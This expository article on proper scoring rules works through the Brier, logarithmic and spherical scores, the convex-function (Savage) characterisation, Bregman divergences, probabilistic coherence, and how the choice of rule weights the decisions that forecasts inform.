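# Proper scoring rules: eliciting honest probabilities, and whether the incentives survive strategic reporting

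## What is a proper scoring rule, and what does it promise?

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast by turning the stated probability and the outcome into a number, which may be a payment or just a score. The rule is proper if a forecaster who wants the highest number on average can do no better than to state the probability she believes. Meteorologists first used such rules to check weather forecasts, and economists use them to draw out people's beliefs. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, also mention public forecasting sites that grade their members with proper rules. Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

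Suppose a forecaster believes that rain will fall tomorrow with probability 0.7. Only she knows this belief, p. She states a report, q, which may differ from p. Let y be 1 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry, and let S(q, y) be her payment for reporting q when the outcome is y. Many reasonable-looking formulas for S are not proper.

The obvious scheme pays her the probability she gave to the actual outcome, which is q if it rains and 1 − q if it does not. Statisticians call this the linear score. If she believes the chance of rain is 0.7, she expects 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), which simplifies to 0.3 + 0.4q. This increases with q, so her best report is 1, even though she is far from certain of rain.

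The Brier score instead pays −(q − y)², the squared distance between report and outcome, with a minus sign so that higher is better.

| Report q | Linear score if rain / if dry | Expected linear score | Brier score if rain / if dry | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.50 | −0.25 / −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 / 0.3 | 0.58 | −0.09 / −0.49 | −0.21 |
| 1 | 1 / 0 | 0.70 | 0 / −1 | −0.30 |

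Squaring the error means that the honest report maximizes the forecaster's expected score. As she raises her report q, each further increase adds less to her score if it rains and subtracts more if it does not. The expected gain and loss balance where p(1 − q) = (1 − p)q, which means q = p. Rearranging the expected Brier score into −(q − p)² − p(1 − p) gives the same result. The forecaster cannot change the second term, and the first penalizes her for reporting anything other than her belief.

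The linear score has the same problem for beliefs other than 0.7. Jolliffe and Stephenson mapped its expected value for every pair of belief and report in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* (2008). The best report is 1 for any belief above one half and 0 for any belief below it. At exactly one half, all reports do equally well. A receiver who pays by this rule therefore learns only whether the belief is above or below one half.

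Bessler (1989) tested in a laboratory whether people exploit an improper rule, using subjects screened for linear utility for money and paying them by such a rule. Over many rounds they behaved as the theory predicts, though inexperienced subjects sometimes missed the best strategy in the early rounds. This suggests that improper rules may work poorly in professional use, since a forecaster who faces the same rule every day has plenty of time to learn how to exploit it.

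### Definitions and three standard rules

The expected score of a report q, for a forecaster whose belief is p, is

p · S(q, 1) + (1 − p) · S(q, 0).

A rule is proper if, for every belief p, the report q = p gives an expected score at least as high as any other report. It is strictly proper if q = p gives a higher expected score than every other report. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) states both definitions for forecasts of any quantity, not only yes/no events, and most later work cites this version.

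A strictly proper rule makes the honest report the forecaster's only best choice, while a rule that is merely proper may let other reports tie with it. A flat fee is proper because no report earns more than the honest one, but every other report earns just as much. A less obvious example is a rule that pays 1 when the report falls on the correct side of one half and 0 otherwise. Our forecaster expects 0.7 from any report above one half, whether she says 0.51, her honest 0.7, or 1. Honesty is among her best choices, but the rule gives her no reason to prefer it to the others.

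Three strictly proper rules come up again and again. For a yes/no event they are:

- the Brier or quadratic score, −(q − y)², which runs from −1 to 0;
- the logarithmic score, ln q if the event happens and ln(1 − q) if it does not, which runs from minus infinity to 0;
- the spherical score, q / √(q² + (1 − q)²) if the event happens and (1 − q) / √(q² + (1 − q)²) if it does not, which runs from 0 to 1.

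Under the logarithmic score, the forecaster with belief 0.7 expects about −0.69 from a report of 0.5 and −0.61 from a report of 0.7. A report of 1 has an expected score of minus infinity, because she gives a dry day a probability of 0.3 and would score minus infinity if it happened. For the spherical score, we can draw the report as an arrow with coordinates (q, 1 − q) and rescale it to length one. The expected score is then the length of the belief (p, 1 − p) measured along that arrow, which is greatest when the two point the same way. Her expected spherical scores for reports of 0.5, 0.7 and 1 are 0.707, 0.762 and 0.700.

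There are infinitely many other proper rules, one family for each convex function. Multiplying every score by the same positive number, or adding an amount that depends only on the outcome, does not change the best report. A receiver who does not want to charge forecasters can therefore pay them 1 − (q − y)², which is never negative.

Other changes to a proper score look just as harmless but make it improper. Weather services often publish a "skill score", which divides a forecaster's improvement over some reference forecast by the greatest improvement possible. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. This happens when the reference comes from the same outcomes that the forecaster is predicting, such as the share of rainy days in the period under test. For the Brier score, the gain from misreporting shrinks as the number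 of forecasts grows, so the problem matters mainly for short records.

### Where the idea came from

Glenn Brier worked at the United States Weather Bureau, where the grading of forecasts had been contentious for decades. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) complained that forecasters were "hedging" or "playing the system", since it is often easier to predict how a forecast will affect their score than to predict the weather. He wanted a scoring scheme that would not influence the forecaster in any undesirable way, and thought that probability forecasts made one possible.

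Brier's own version of the score is a loss that adds the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. For a yes/no event, it is twice the squared error in the table above. Brier works through ten forecasts from a period in which it rained three times. The actual forecasts scored 0.19. A forecaster with no ability to tell one day from another would have done best by saying 0.3 every time, for a score of 0.42; saying 0.2 every time would have scored 0.44. Forecasting the most frequent outcome, no rain, with certainty every time would have scored 0.60. Brier wrote that a forecaster who hopes to win by writing down only zeros and ones, without the skill to justify them, "is fooling nobody but himself".

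Neither of those two constant forecasts, 0.42 and 0.44, involves any skill, yet one scores better than the other. Jolliffe and Stephenson proved that this drawback comes with properness. No proper rule that scores each forecast separately and averages the results can give all constant forecasts the same expected score, so no single score means "no skill". They thought properness was more important than equal scores for constant forecasts, which seems right if the aim is to learn what forecasters believe.

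Brier's argument was mostly about frequencies in a series of forecasts. The logarithmic score came from the statistician I. J. Good, who lectured to the Royal Statistical Society in September 1951 on how to encourage people to make accurate probability estimates. The lecture was published in 1952 as *Rational Decisions*. Waghmare and Ziegel credit John McCarthy, better known for designing the programming language Lisp, with the first clear statement of properness, in a 1956 paper on the value of information. In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) described a client who pays a weatherman according to the probabilities he gave and the weather that followed. The client's first problem is to get the weatherman to reveal his "actual subjective probabilities", and the second is to get him to do as much research as the client would want. The solution amounted to selling the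 weatherman the client's business and adding a fair side bet on the weather. McCarthy added that Gleason had found an error in the paper for the case of only two kinds of weather, and that he himself had lost interest before understanding what was wrong.

The spherical score came out of psychology in the 1960s, and the word "proper" apparently dates from a 1968 paper by Winkler and Murphy. Leonard Savage, one of the founders of the theory of subjective probability, made scoring rules part of that theory in a 1971 paper. Sono (2006) notes that the paper came out a month after Savage's death and drew on at least ten years of discussion with the Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti, in a commentary on the closing section of Savage's paper titled *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について*. By then weather forecasting was only one example, and the subject had widened to eliciting anyone's opinion about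 anything.

### Honest, accurate and calibrated

A strictly proper rule rewards honesty, which means only that the forecaster's report equals their belief. The belief may still be a bad one. Jolliffe and Stephenson object to calling p the "true probability" of the event, since two forecasters can hold different beliefs about the same day and both report honestly.

The rule does give the better-informed forecaster a higher score on average. Suppose it rains on 20% of days of a certain kind, and one forecaster believes the chance of rain on those days is 0.7 while another believes it is 0.2. If both report honestly, their average Brier scores are −0.41 and −0.16 a day. The first forecaster has good reason to study harder, but until she does, reporting 0.7 still gives her the highest expected score according to her own beliefs. Scores also depend on how predictable the events are. A forecaster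 in a desert can have a better average score than an excellent forecaster on a coast with changeable weather, so Gneiting and Raftery advise comparing forecasters only on the same set of events.

A series of forecasts is calibrated if events given probability q happen a share q of the time. Someone who says 0.3 every day, in a place where it rains on three days in ten, has a calibrated record but is dishonest every morning she can see a storm coming. Poor calibration doesn't imply dishonesty either. Brier tabulated 85 rain forecasts, and when the stated probability was 0.8 or more, it rained only about half the time. Nothing in the paper suggests that anyone misreported, and Brier advised adjusting the scale.

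### What the guarantee assumes

The proof that honest reporting gives the best expected score is arithmetic, and it applies to a real forecaster only under certain conditions. The following sections relax those conditions one at a time.

- The forecaster maximises her expected payment. Someone who dislikes risk may not: in the table above, a report of 0.5 earns −0.25 under the Brier score whatever the weather, and a cautious forecaster might take that certainty over the slightly better gamble of reporting 0.7.
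- She has no rival. If only the best score in a group wins a prize, she wants to come first, and a high average may not be the way to do it.
- She has no stake in the decision that her report will trigger. The computer scientist Craig Boutilier observes that work on scoring rules usually takes this for granted: Boutilier describes the standard expert as one who gets utility only from the quality of the prediction. A forecaster who also sells umbrellas is a different case.
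- She cannot affect the outcome, either directly or through what people do when they hear the forecast. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, point out that most of the literature assumes this and that McCarthy did so explicitly in 1956, writing that neither the forecaster nor the client "can influence the predicted event".
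- The outcome will become known, and she will be there to collect the payment. For tomorrow's rain this is trivial. For an event a century away, or one that would leave nobody to pay her, it fails.

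## Why does every proper scoring rule come from a convex function?

For a yes/no event, each proper rule corresponds to a convex curve over the probabilities from 0 to 1. The curve's height at p is the payment that an honest forecaster with belief p expects. Convex means that the straight line between any two points on the curve never runs below it. Any such curve also gives a proper rule. If the curve is strictly convex, meaning it has no straight stretches, the rule is strictly proper.

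Call the curve G and its slope at q G′(q). The payments are

S(q, 1) = G(q) + (1 − q)G′(q) if the event happens,

S(q, 0) = G(q) − qG′(q) if it does not.

Statisticians call this pair of formulas the Savage representation, after Leonard Savage's 1971 paper. Savage described his version as "figurative", and Gneiting and Raftery later gave a rigorous one.

### The curve and its tangents

If a forecaster believes an event has probability p and reports q, her expected payment is p · S(q, 1) + (1 − p) · S(q, 0). For a fixed q, the graph of this payment against p is a straight line from S(q, 0) at p = 0 to S(q, 1) at p = 1, so choosing a report means choosing a line. Under the Brier score, a report of 0.7 gives the line that rises from −0.49 to −0.09, and a report of 0.5 gives the flat line at −0.25. At a belief of 0.7, the first line is the better choice because its height is −0.21.

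Suppose first that a rule is proper, and let G(p) be the expected score of an honest forecaster with belief p. The expected score of any fixed report, plotted against the forecaster's belief, is a straight line. Since no report beats the honest one, G(p) is the height of the highest line at p. The maximum of a set of straight lines is always convex. To see this, take two beliefs and a third between them. Each line's height at the third belief is a weighted average of its heights at the other two, where it lies no higher than G. So no line at the third belief is higher than the same weighted average of G's two values, and therefore neither is G.

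The line for report q meets the curve at p = q, by the definition of G, and never rises above it, so it is the tangent at q, with height G(q) and slope G′(q) there. The line's height at the right edge, a distance 1 − q away, is S(q, 1) = G(q) + (1 − q)G′(q). Its height at the left edge, a distance q away, is S(q, 0) = G(q) − qG′(q).

For the other direction, start from any convex G and pay by the two formulas. A forecaster with belief p who reports q expects

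p[G(q) + (1 − q)G′(q)] + (1 − p)[G(q) − qG′(q)] = G(q) + G′(q)(p − q).

The right-hand side is the height at p of the tangent drawn at q. A tangent to a convex curve never lies above it, so her expected score is at most G(p), and the honest report q = p achieves it. If G is strictly convex, the tangent at q touches the curve only at q, so every dishonest report has a lower expected score.

The same picture shows why the linear score is not proper. Its line for report q runs from 1 − q on the left to q on the right, so all its lines cross at (0.5, 0.5), and their upper edge is a V whose height is the larger of p and 1 − p. The V is convex, but the line for an honest report usually lies below it. At a belief of 0.7, the line for report 0.7 has height 0.58, while the V has height 0.7. If the receiver instead assigns the steepest rising line to all reports above one half and the steepest falling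 line to all reports below it, the result is the earlier rule that pays 1 for being on the correct side of one half. That rule is proper but not strictly proper, because the arms of the V are straight and all reports on the same arm share one tangent.

At the corner of the V, many lines touch the curve without crossing it, with slopes anywhere from −1 to 1. The receiver may use any of them to set the payment for a report of exactly one half. Below, "tangent" includes these lines, and G′(q) at a corner means the slope of the line the receiver chose.

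### Three curves and their rules

| Rule | G(p) | G′(p) |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | p² − p | 2p − 1 |
| Logarithmic | p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) | ln p − ln(1 − p) |
| Spherical | √(p² + (1 − p)²) | (2p − 1) / √(p² + (1 − p)²) |

For the Brier score, the payment is q² − q + (1 − q)(2q − 1) = −(1 − q)² if the event happens and q² − q − q(2q − 1) = −q² if it does not. Both match −(q − y)².

For the logarithmic score, the first formula gives

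q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q) + (1 − q) ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q).

In the first formula, the ln(1 − q) terms cancel and the ln q terms add up to ln q. In the second, the ln q terms cancel, which leaves ln(1 − q).

For the spherical score, the payment if the event happens is r + (1 − q)(2q − 1)/r, where r = √(q² + (1 − q)²). Putting both terms over r gives the numerator q² + (1 − q)² + (1 − q)(2q − 1), which equals q. So the payment is q/r, and the same steps give (1 − q)/r if the event does not happen.

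Textbooks often pair the quadratic score with p² instead of p² − p. With p², the formulas give a payment of 2q − q² if the event happens, which is the Brier payment plus 1, and −q² if it does not, which is the Brier payment. The extra 1 depends only on the outcome, so the best report stays the same. In general, adding a straight line a + bp to G adds a + b to the payment if the event happens and a if it does not. The line shifts the curve and all its tangents by the same amount at each p, so the gaps between them don't change. Waghmare and Ziegel call two such rules "strongly equivalent", or just "equivalent" if the payments are also multiplied by a positive constant. Gneiting and Raftery's curve for the yes/no Brier score is −2p(1 − p), which is twice the one in the table and matches Brier's original version of the score.

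Convex curves also arise outside forecasting, when someone chooses the best of several actions under uncertainty. For example, suppose a vendor earns 100 by opening a stall on a dry day, loses 60 by opening it on a wet one, and earns nothing by staying at home. If the probability of rain is p, opening earns 100 − 160p on average. The vendor's best expected profit is this line up to p = 0.625 and zero beyond it, which is again the upper edge of a set of lines. If this curve is used as G, the scoring rule pays a forecaster who reports a probability below 0.625 the same amounts, 100 if the day is dry and −60 if it rains. The forecaster receives the vendor's profit, so McCarthy could solve the weatherman's incentive problem by selling the weatherman the business.

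*Proper scoring rules with arbitrary value functions* (Fang, Stinchcombe and Whinston, 2010) uses the same correspondence to design payments. A client who knows how much an expert's opinion is worth at each possible belief can look for a rule whose G matches that value. Under such a rule, the expert produces a report only when it is worth more to the client than it costs the expert.

### The loss from a false report

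A forecaster with belief p who reports q expects the height of the tangent at q, measured at p. An honest report would have given her G(p). The difference is her expected loss:

D(p, q) = G(p) − G(q) − G′(q)(p − q).

This is the Bregman divergence, which takes its name from a 1967 paper by L. M. Bregman on finding a common point of convex sets. The theories of scoring rules and of these divergences developed largely separately. *Proper Scoring Rules and Bregman Divergences* (Ovcharov, 2015) put them in one framework, where D is the vertical distance from the tangent up to the curve. D is never negative, and if G is strictly convex, D is zero only for an honest report. D grows faster as the report moves away from the belief if the curve bends more sharply, so the rate differs from rule to rule.

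For the Brier score, D(p, q) = p² − p − q² + q − (2q − 1)(p − q). The linear terms cancel, leaving (p − q)². For the logarithmic score the same substitution gives

D(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

In information theory, this is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from p. It is one of the φ-divergences, a family of measures of the difference between two distributions that also includes the total variation and Hellinger distances. Waghmare and Ziegel note that it is the only φ-divergence that comes from a proper scoring rule.

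As a check, take a belief of 0.7 and a report of 0.5. The formula gives 0.7 ln 1.4 + 0.3 ln 0.6, or about 0.082. This matches the difference between the expected scores from reporting 0.7 (−0.611) and reporting 0.5 (−0.693).

The loss usually changes if belief and report trade places:

| Rule | Belief 0.7, report 0.5 | Belief 0.5, report 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.0400 | 0.0400 |
| Logarithmic | 0.0823 | 0.0872 |
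| Spherical | 0.0545 | 0.0506 |

The receiver always draws the tangent at the report, so the two columns measure gaps from different tangents. With the logarithmic score, the difference can be infinite. Someone who is certain of rain but reports 0.5 loses ln 2, about 0.69, while someone who believes 0.5 but reports certainty has an infinite expected loss.

Among smooth, strictly convex curves for a yes/no event, only quadratic ones give a symmetric divergence. Setting D(p, q) equal to D(q, p) gives 2G(p) − 2G(q) = (p − q)(G′(p) + G′(q)). Differentiating both sides with respect to p and rearranging gives G′(q) = G′(p) − (p − q)G″(p), where G″ is the rate at which the slope changes. For fixed p, the right-hand side is a straight line in q, so the slope of G is a straight line and G is quadratic. Ovcharov extended this argument to a large class of forecasts of continuous quantities, where again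 only quadratic divergences are symmetric.

### More than two outcomes

With m possible outcomes, a belief is a list of probabilities p = (p₁, …, pₘ) that add up to 1. For rain, snow and dry weather, these lists fill a triangle. The graph of G becomes a bowl over the triangle, and planes that touch the bowl from below replace the tangent lines.

A subgradient records the slopes of such a plane. At a report q, it is a list of numbers g₁, …, gₘ such that

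G(p) ≥ G(q) + g₁(p₁ − q₁) + … + gₘ(pₘ − qₘ) for every belief p.

Where the bowl is smooth, the ordinary partial derivatives will serve. At a crease several planes fit, as at the corner of the V. The payment for report q when outcome i happens is the height of the plane at the corner of the triangle where i is certain:

S(q, i) = G(q) + gᵢ − (g₁q₁ + … + gₘqₘ).

Averaging this over the forecaster's belief gives the right-hand side of the inequality above, so her expected score is at most G(p), which she achieves by reporting honestly. The converse also carries over, because the maximum of a set of linear functions is convex.

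If G is the sum of the squared probabilities, its partial derivatives are 2qᵢ, and the formula gives the quadratic score, 2qᵢ minus the sum of the squares. An honest report of 0.5 for rain, 0.3 for snow and 0.2 for dry weather earns 0.62 if it rains, 0.22 if it snows and 0.02 if it stays dry. The expected score under that belief is 0.38, which equals G, the sum of the squares.

Paying the partial derivatives alone would not elicit honest reports. In this example the payment would be 2qᵢ, twice the linear score, and the forecaster would do best to put everything on rain. The problem arises because the differences pᵢ − qᵢ add up to zero, so adding the same number to every gᵢ leaves the inequality intact. A valid subgradient can therefore include a bonus that depends on the report, and paying that bonus would ruin the incentives. The last term in the formula, together with G(q), removes it.

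John McCarthy's 1956 characterisation deals with the bonus differently. It extends G from probabilities to all lists of non-negative numbers by requiring that multiplying every entry by a positive factor multiplies G by the same factor. For such functions, the correction is zero by Euler's theorem, and the payments are just the partial derivatives of G. The spherical score needs no change, since its G is the length of the list p, which already scales this way. For the logarithmic score, the sum of pᵢ ln pᵢ does not, and its partial derivatives are ln pᵢ + 1, a mismatch Jacob Marschak pointed out in 1959. Dividing each pᵢ inside the logarithm by the total of the list fixes this. The total is 1 for probabilities, so G has the same values as before, but its partial derivatives are now ln pᵢ.

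In the lecture notes *Convexity and incentive design*, Border gives a short proof that shows where the scaling condition matters. McCarthy's 1956 paper gave no proof. According to Waggoner's *Linear Functions to the Extended Reals* (2021), McCarthy asserted that "any convex function of a set of probabilities may serve" and added only that one must take the derivative "in a suitable generalized sense". Hendrickson and Buehler used convex analysis to generalise the result in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters* (1971), and Gneiting and Raftery extended it to forecasts of any kind of quantity.

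### Scores of minus infinity

The logarithmic score causes a difficulty at probabilities 0 and 1. At p = 0, its curve has height 0, but the curve steepens without limit as p approaches 0, so the tangent there is vertical. The Savage formula then correctly gives S(0, 1) = −∞, since a forecaster who called rain impossible should score ln 0 if it rains. But for a dry day, the formula contains zero times infinity, which is undefined. Savage avoided the problem by deliberately restricting his theorem to finite scores, which excluded the logarithmic rule.

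Gneiting and Raftery allow scores of minus infinity under a condition they call regularity. A regular rule never gives a score above some fixed amount, and it may give minus infinity only when an outcome happens to which the report gave probability zero. An honest forecaster does not expect to receive that score, because she believes the outcome cannot happen, and the calculation counts zero times minus infinity as zero. Scores of plus infinity would be useless, because if some report scored plus infinity when it rained, everyone who gave rain any chance would want to make that report. If the same report could also score minus infinity, its expected score would be undefined.

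Nobody had rigorously answered two remaining questions, which Waggoner thought might surprise even experts. The first was whether every convex function yields a proper rule when vertical tangents are allowed. The second was whether the choice among several tangents at a point can determine whether the rule is strictly proper.

Waggoner's answer uses a broader kind of linear function, one that may take infinite values. Such a function can be plus infinity on one side of a plane through the origin and minus infinity on the other. On the plane, it is either an ordinary linear function or splits again in the same way, one dimension lower. With these functions as slopes, a convex function has a tangent, possibly a vertical one, at every point where it is finite. A convex function G that is finite for every possible belief yields at least one scoring rule, and every rule it yields is proper. Whichever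 tangents the receiver picks, the rule is strictly proper if G is strictly convex and is not if G has a straight stretch.

The result also covers proper rules that reveal little about a forecaster's beliefs. Suppose any report strictly between 0 and 1 scores 0, while a report of exactly 0 or 1 scores 1 if it is right and minus infinity if it is wrong. The expected score from honest reporting is then 0 for every belief strictly between 0 and 1, and 1 at the two ends, which is still a convex function. Only a forecaster who is certain can gain by reporting 0 or 1, so the rule is proper, but it doesn't help distinguish a belief of 0.2 from one of 0.9.

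The first answer changes if the receiver accepts only some reports. Suppose that forecasters must report a probability from 0.25 to 0.75, and that the logarithmic curve is rescaled to fit that interval. The tangent at 0.25 is still vertical, but rain and no rain now lie on opposite sides of it. The formula therefore gives a score of minus infinity if it rains and plus infinity if it does not. This curve gives no legitimate rule unless the receiver excludes reports of exactly 0.25 and 0.75. Waggoner works out exactly which convex functions avoid this problem when the receiver restricts reports.

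For a yes/no event, G leaves the receiver almost no choice of scoring rule, because a convex curve has a single tangent everywhere except at its corners, and it has at most countably many of those. With finitely many outcomes, the creases where G has more than one tangent are also negligible. Forecasts of a continuous quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature, are harder. The forecaster reports a probability density, and every density has functions arbitrarily close to it that are negative somewhere. If G uses the logarithm of the density, it is undefined for those functions, so the usual test for a unique tangent, differentiability, fails.

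*Proper scoring rules and Bregman divergence* (Ovcharov, 2018) gives conditions under which a general convex function G corresponds to exactly one proper scoring rule. The approach, also used in the 2015 paper, considers only directions in which one can move slightly both forwards and backwards without leaving the domain of G. At some densities, these directions do not cover everything, but there are enough of them that two different payment functions could not agree along them all. If the slopes of G along these directions all come from one payment function, that function is the only one possible. Ovcharov judged the result general enough to cover every scoring rule that people use in practice for densities.

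### Scores and the axioms of probability

So far the forecaster has had a belief that obeys the rules of probability. The geometry of G also gives her a reason to have one. Suppose that she states probabilities for several related events, and that the receiver scores each with a proper rule and adds up the results. Her forecast is coherent if some assignment of probabilities to all the possible situations agrees with every number she stated. Predd, Seiringer and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved two things about any continuous, strictly proper rule:

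- If a forecast is incoherent, some coherent forecast scores strictly better in every possible situation.
- If a forecast is coherent, no other forecast does at least as well in every possible situation.

Their example has two events, one of which includes the other, such as heavy rain and rain of any kind. One forecaster gives heavy rain a probability of 0.6 and any rain 0.9. Another gives 0.95 and 0.55, which is incoherent because heavy rain cannot be likelier than rain. The table adds a third forecast, 0.75 for both, and shows the total Brier score of each.

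| What happens | 0.6 and 0.9 | 0.95 and 0.55 | 0.75 and 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain | −0.170 | −0.205 | −0.125 |
| Light rain only | −0.370 | −1.105 | −0.625 |
| No rain | −1.170 | −1.205 | −1.125 |

The incoherent forecast comes last in every row. Neither of the coherent ones beats the other throughout.

The proof treats a forecast for n events as a point in n dimensions. Each possible situation is also a point, with a coordinate of 1 for each event that happens and 0 for each that does not. In this example, the situations are (1, 1), (0, 1) and (0, 0). De Finetti had shown that the coherent forecasts are exactly the weighted averages of these points, which here fill the triangle between them.

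The payment S(q, y) is the height at y of the tangent to G at q, so it equals G(y) − D(y, q), where D(y, q) is the divergence from y to the forecast q. The forecaster cannot change G(y), so for any given y, a smaller divergence means a better score.

Now take an incoherent forecast f, which lies outside the set of coherent ones, and let g be the coherent forecast with the smallest divergence D(g, f). For ordinary distance, the line from f to g meets the set at a right angle or a wider one, so g is nearer than f to every point of the set. Bregman divergences satisfy a corresponding inequality. For every possible situation v,

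D(v, g) ≤ D(v, f) − D(g, f).

So moving from f to g raises the score by at least D(g, f), whatever the outcome. For the forecast of 0.95 and 0.55, the nearest coherent point under the Brier score is 0.75 and 0.75, and D(g, f) is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. The scores in the table's third column are better than those in the second by 0.08, 0.48 and 0.08.

The second half of the theorem follows from strict properness. A coherent forecast f is a weighted average of the possible situations. If a forecaster's beliefs match those weights, f is the honest report, and strict properness gives it a higher expected score than any other forecast. A forecast that scored at least as well as f in every situation would also score at least as well on average, so no other forecast can do this.

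De Finetti proved the result for the quadratic score. Dennis Lindley generalised it in 1982, but only up to a transformation of the forecasts, which made the result hard to interpret. Predd and colleagues removed the transformation and covered unbounded rules such as the logarithmic one, using an extra argument for forecasts that include probabilities of 0 or 1. Their theorem holds even if the receiver scores different events by different rules. If the rules are proper but not strictly so, the incoherent forecaster may tie with her coherent rival instead of losing, as she would if both were paid a flat fee. Predd and colleagues left open whether the theorem holds for discontinuous rules, which come from curves with corners.

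They described the theorem as a partial vindication of probability. The older argument for obeying the probability axioms is that someone with incoherent probabilities will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. The scoring argument doesn't require anyone to offer those bets, only that the forecaster wants to be accurate by some proper measure. However, the correction depends on the scoring rule. The nearest coherent forecast to 0.95 and 0.55 is 0.75 for both events under the Brier score, but about 0.83 for both under the logarithmic score. So a forecaster can know that her probabilities are incoherent without knowing which to change, or by how much.

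## How much does a false report cost, and does the choice of rule matter?

Under a strictly proper rule, every false report lowers the forecaster's expected score, but a small misreport lowers it very little. Suppose a client pays 100(1 − (q − y)²) dollars, which turns the Brier score into a payment between $0 and $100. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 expects $79.00 if she reports it. She expects $78.75 if she reports 0.75, a loss of 25 cents, $78 if she reports 0.8, and $75 if she reports 0.9.

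Any rule with a smooth curve G behaves this way. As the report moves away from the belief, the expected loss, which is the Bregman divergence D(p, q), changes at the rate (q − p)G″(q). The rate is zero at q = p, so the first tiny step away from honesty is free. Adding up all the steps gives

D(p, q) = ∫ |t − p| G″(t) dt, taken over every t between p and q.

If G″ barely changes between the belief and the report, this is about

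½G″(p)(q − p)².

Halving a misreport therefore cuts its cost to a quarter. A slight outside reason to shade a forecast can outweigh a penalty this small. The client can multiply all payments by ten, but that multiplies the bill by ten as well. Choosing a different curve instead changes which misreports are expensive:

| Rule | G″(t) | At t = 0.001 | At t = 0.1 | At t = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
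| Brier | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Logarithmic | 1 / (t(1 − t)) | 1,001 | 11.1 | 4 |
| Spherical | 1 / (t² + (1 − t)²)^(3/2) | 1.00 | 1.35 | 2.83 |

Under the Brier score, misreporting a probability by 0.01 carries the same expected penalty anywhere between 0 and 1. The penalty is largest near one half under the spherical score, and near 0 and 1 under the logarithmic score.

### The decisions behind a score

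G″ also has a meaning in terms of the decisions people base on forecasts. The street vendor in the previous section stays at home if the probability of rain is above 0.625. The vendor loses 100 by staying at home on a dry day and 60 by opening on a wet day. Dividing each loss by their sum gives 0.625 and 0.375. Any yes/no decision of this kind can be rescaled in the same way, so that the loss is t for a false alarm and 1 − t for a missed event. The expected loss is then (1 − p)t from acting and p(1 − t) from not acting. The second exceeds the first by p − t, so acting is better when p is above the threshold t, and the wrong choice adds |p − t| to the expected loss.

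Suppose people with different thresholds all rely on the same forecast. If the forecaster believes p but reports q, everyone whose threshold t lies between the two makes the wrong choice, and each expects to lose |t − p|. If G″(t) is the number of people at threshold t, their total expected loss is exactly the integral above. For the Brier score, G″(t) = 2 at every threshold, so a belief of 0.7 and a report of 0.5 give a total of 0.04, as in the earlier table.

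The payments can be split by threshold in the same way. If the event happens, everyone with a threshold t above q has failed to act and loses 1 − t. If it does not, everyone with a threshold below q has acted unnecessarily and loses t. With a weight of 2 at every threshold, the weighted losses add up to (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it does not, which are the Brier losses. With the logarithmic weight, they add up to −ln q and −ln(1 − q).

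*A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (Schervish, 1989) proved that this method of comparing forecasters covers all proper scoring rules and all simple two-way decisions. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (Reid and Williamson, 2009) traces the formula back to a 1966 paper by Shuford and colleagues. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) credits Schervish with recognising that the formula adds up decisions with different costs. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) checked the logarithmic version numerically on several methods of combining forecasts, and the weighted decision losses matched each method's shortfall in log score to four decimal places.

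Because rules weight decisions differently, they can rank two imperfect forecasters differently. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) compared day-ahead forecasts of solar flares from four institutions. The Korean Space Weather Agency had a lower average Brier loss than Trinity College Dublin, 0.184 against 0.193, but its average logarithmic loss was infinite, while Trinity's was 0.587. The agency must have given zero probability to an outcome that then occurred, and a single such forecast is enough to make the average infinite.

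Dimitriadis and colleagues avoid relying on a single rule by plotting each forecaster's average loss at every threshold, in a graph called a Murphy diagram. A forecaster whose curve is lower throughout does better under every proper rule. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's forecasts beat the Korean ones in this way. When two curves cross, the ranking can depend on how much weight the rule gives each threshold.

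Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with an infinite record, so they advise choosing a rule to suit the application. Hu and Kash (2025), in *Choice of Scoring Rules for Indirect Elicitation of Properties with Parametric Assumptions*, found little research on how to choose, and observed that most people use one of a few standard rules. They studied forecasts of quantities such as a variance, which one can calculate from the mean and the mean of the squares. They scored each part separately and took a weighted sum of the scores, using models that could not fit the truth exactly. In their simulations, the best estimate often came from giving one part no weight rather than weighting the parts equally.

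### Putting the weight where the decision lies

If a client knows roughly where the decision threshold lies, they can choose a scoring rule that concentrates its weight there. In a medical example from Flores and colleagues, doctors may prescribe tamoxifen to prevent breast cancer when a patient's risk is high enough, but guidelines disagree on whether that means 1.66%, 2% or 3%. The Brier score puts only 1.34% of its weight between 1.66% and 3%, and the rest on thresholds that are irrelevant to this decision.

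Their solution is to move any forecast that falls outside the range to the nearest end, apply the Brier score, and subtract the part of the loss that even a perfect forecast would incur. They compared four statistical models of breast cancer risk, one of them tuned to a threshold of 2%. Under the ordinary Brier score, the tuned model was the worst, with a loss of 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others. Under their score, with a range of 1.66% to 3%, it was the best, with a loss of 0.000545 against 0.000662. Moderate changes to the ends of the range did not alter this ranking.

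The restricted rule is proper but not strictly proper. It scores reported risks of 10% and 40% the same, since the hospital would give the drug at either risk. If the hospital later wants to use the same forecasts to decide about surgery, the forecasters may have had no incentive to make them accurate enough for that decision.

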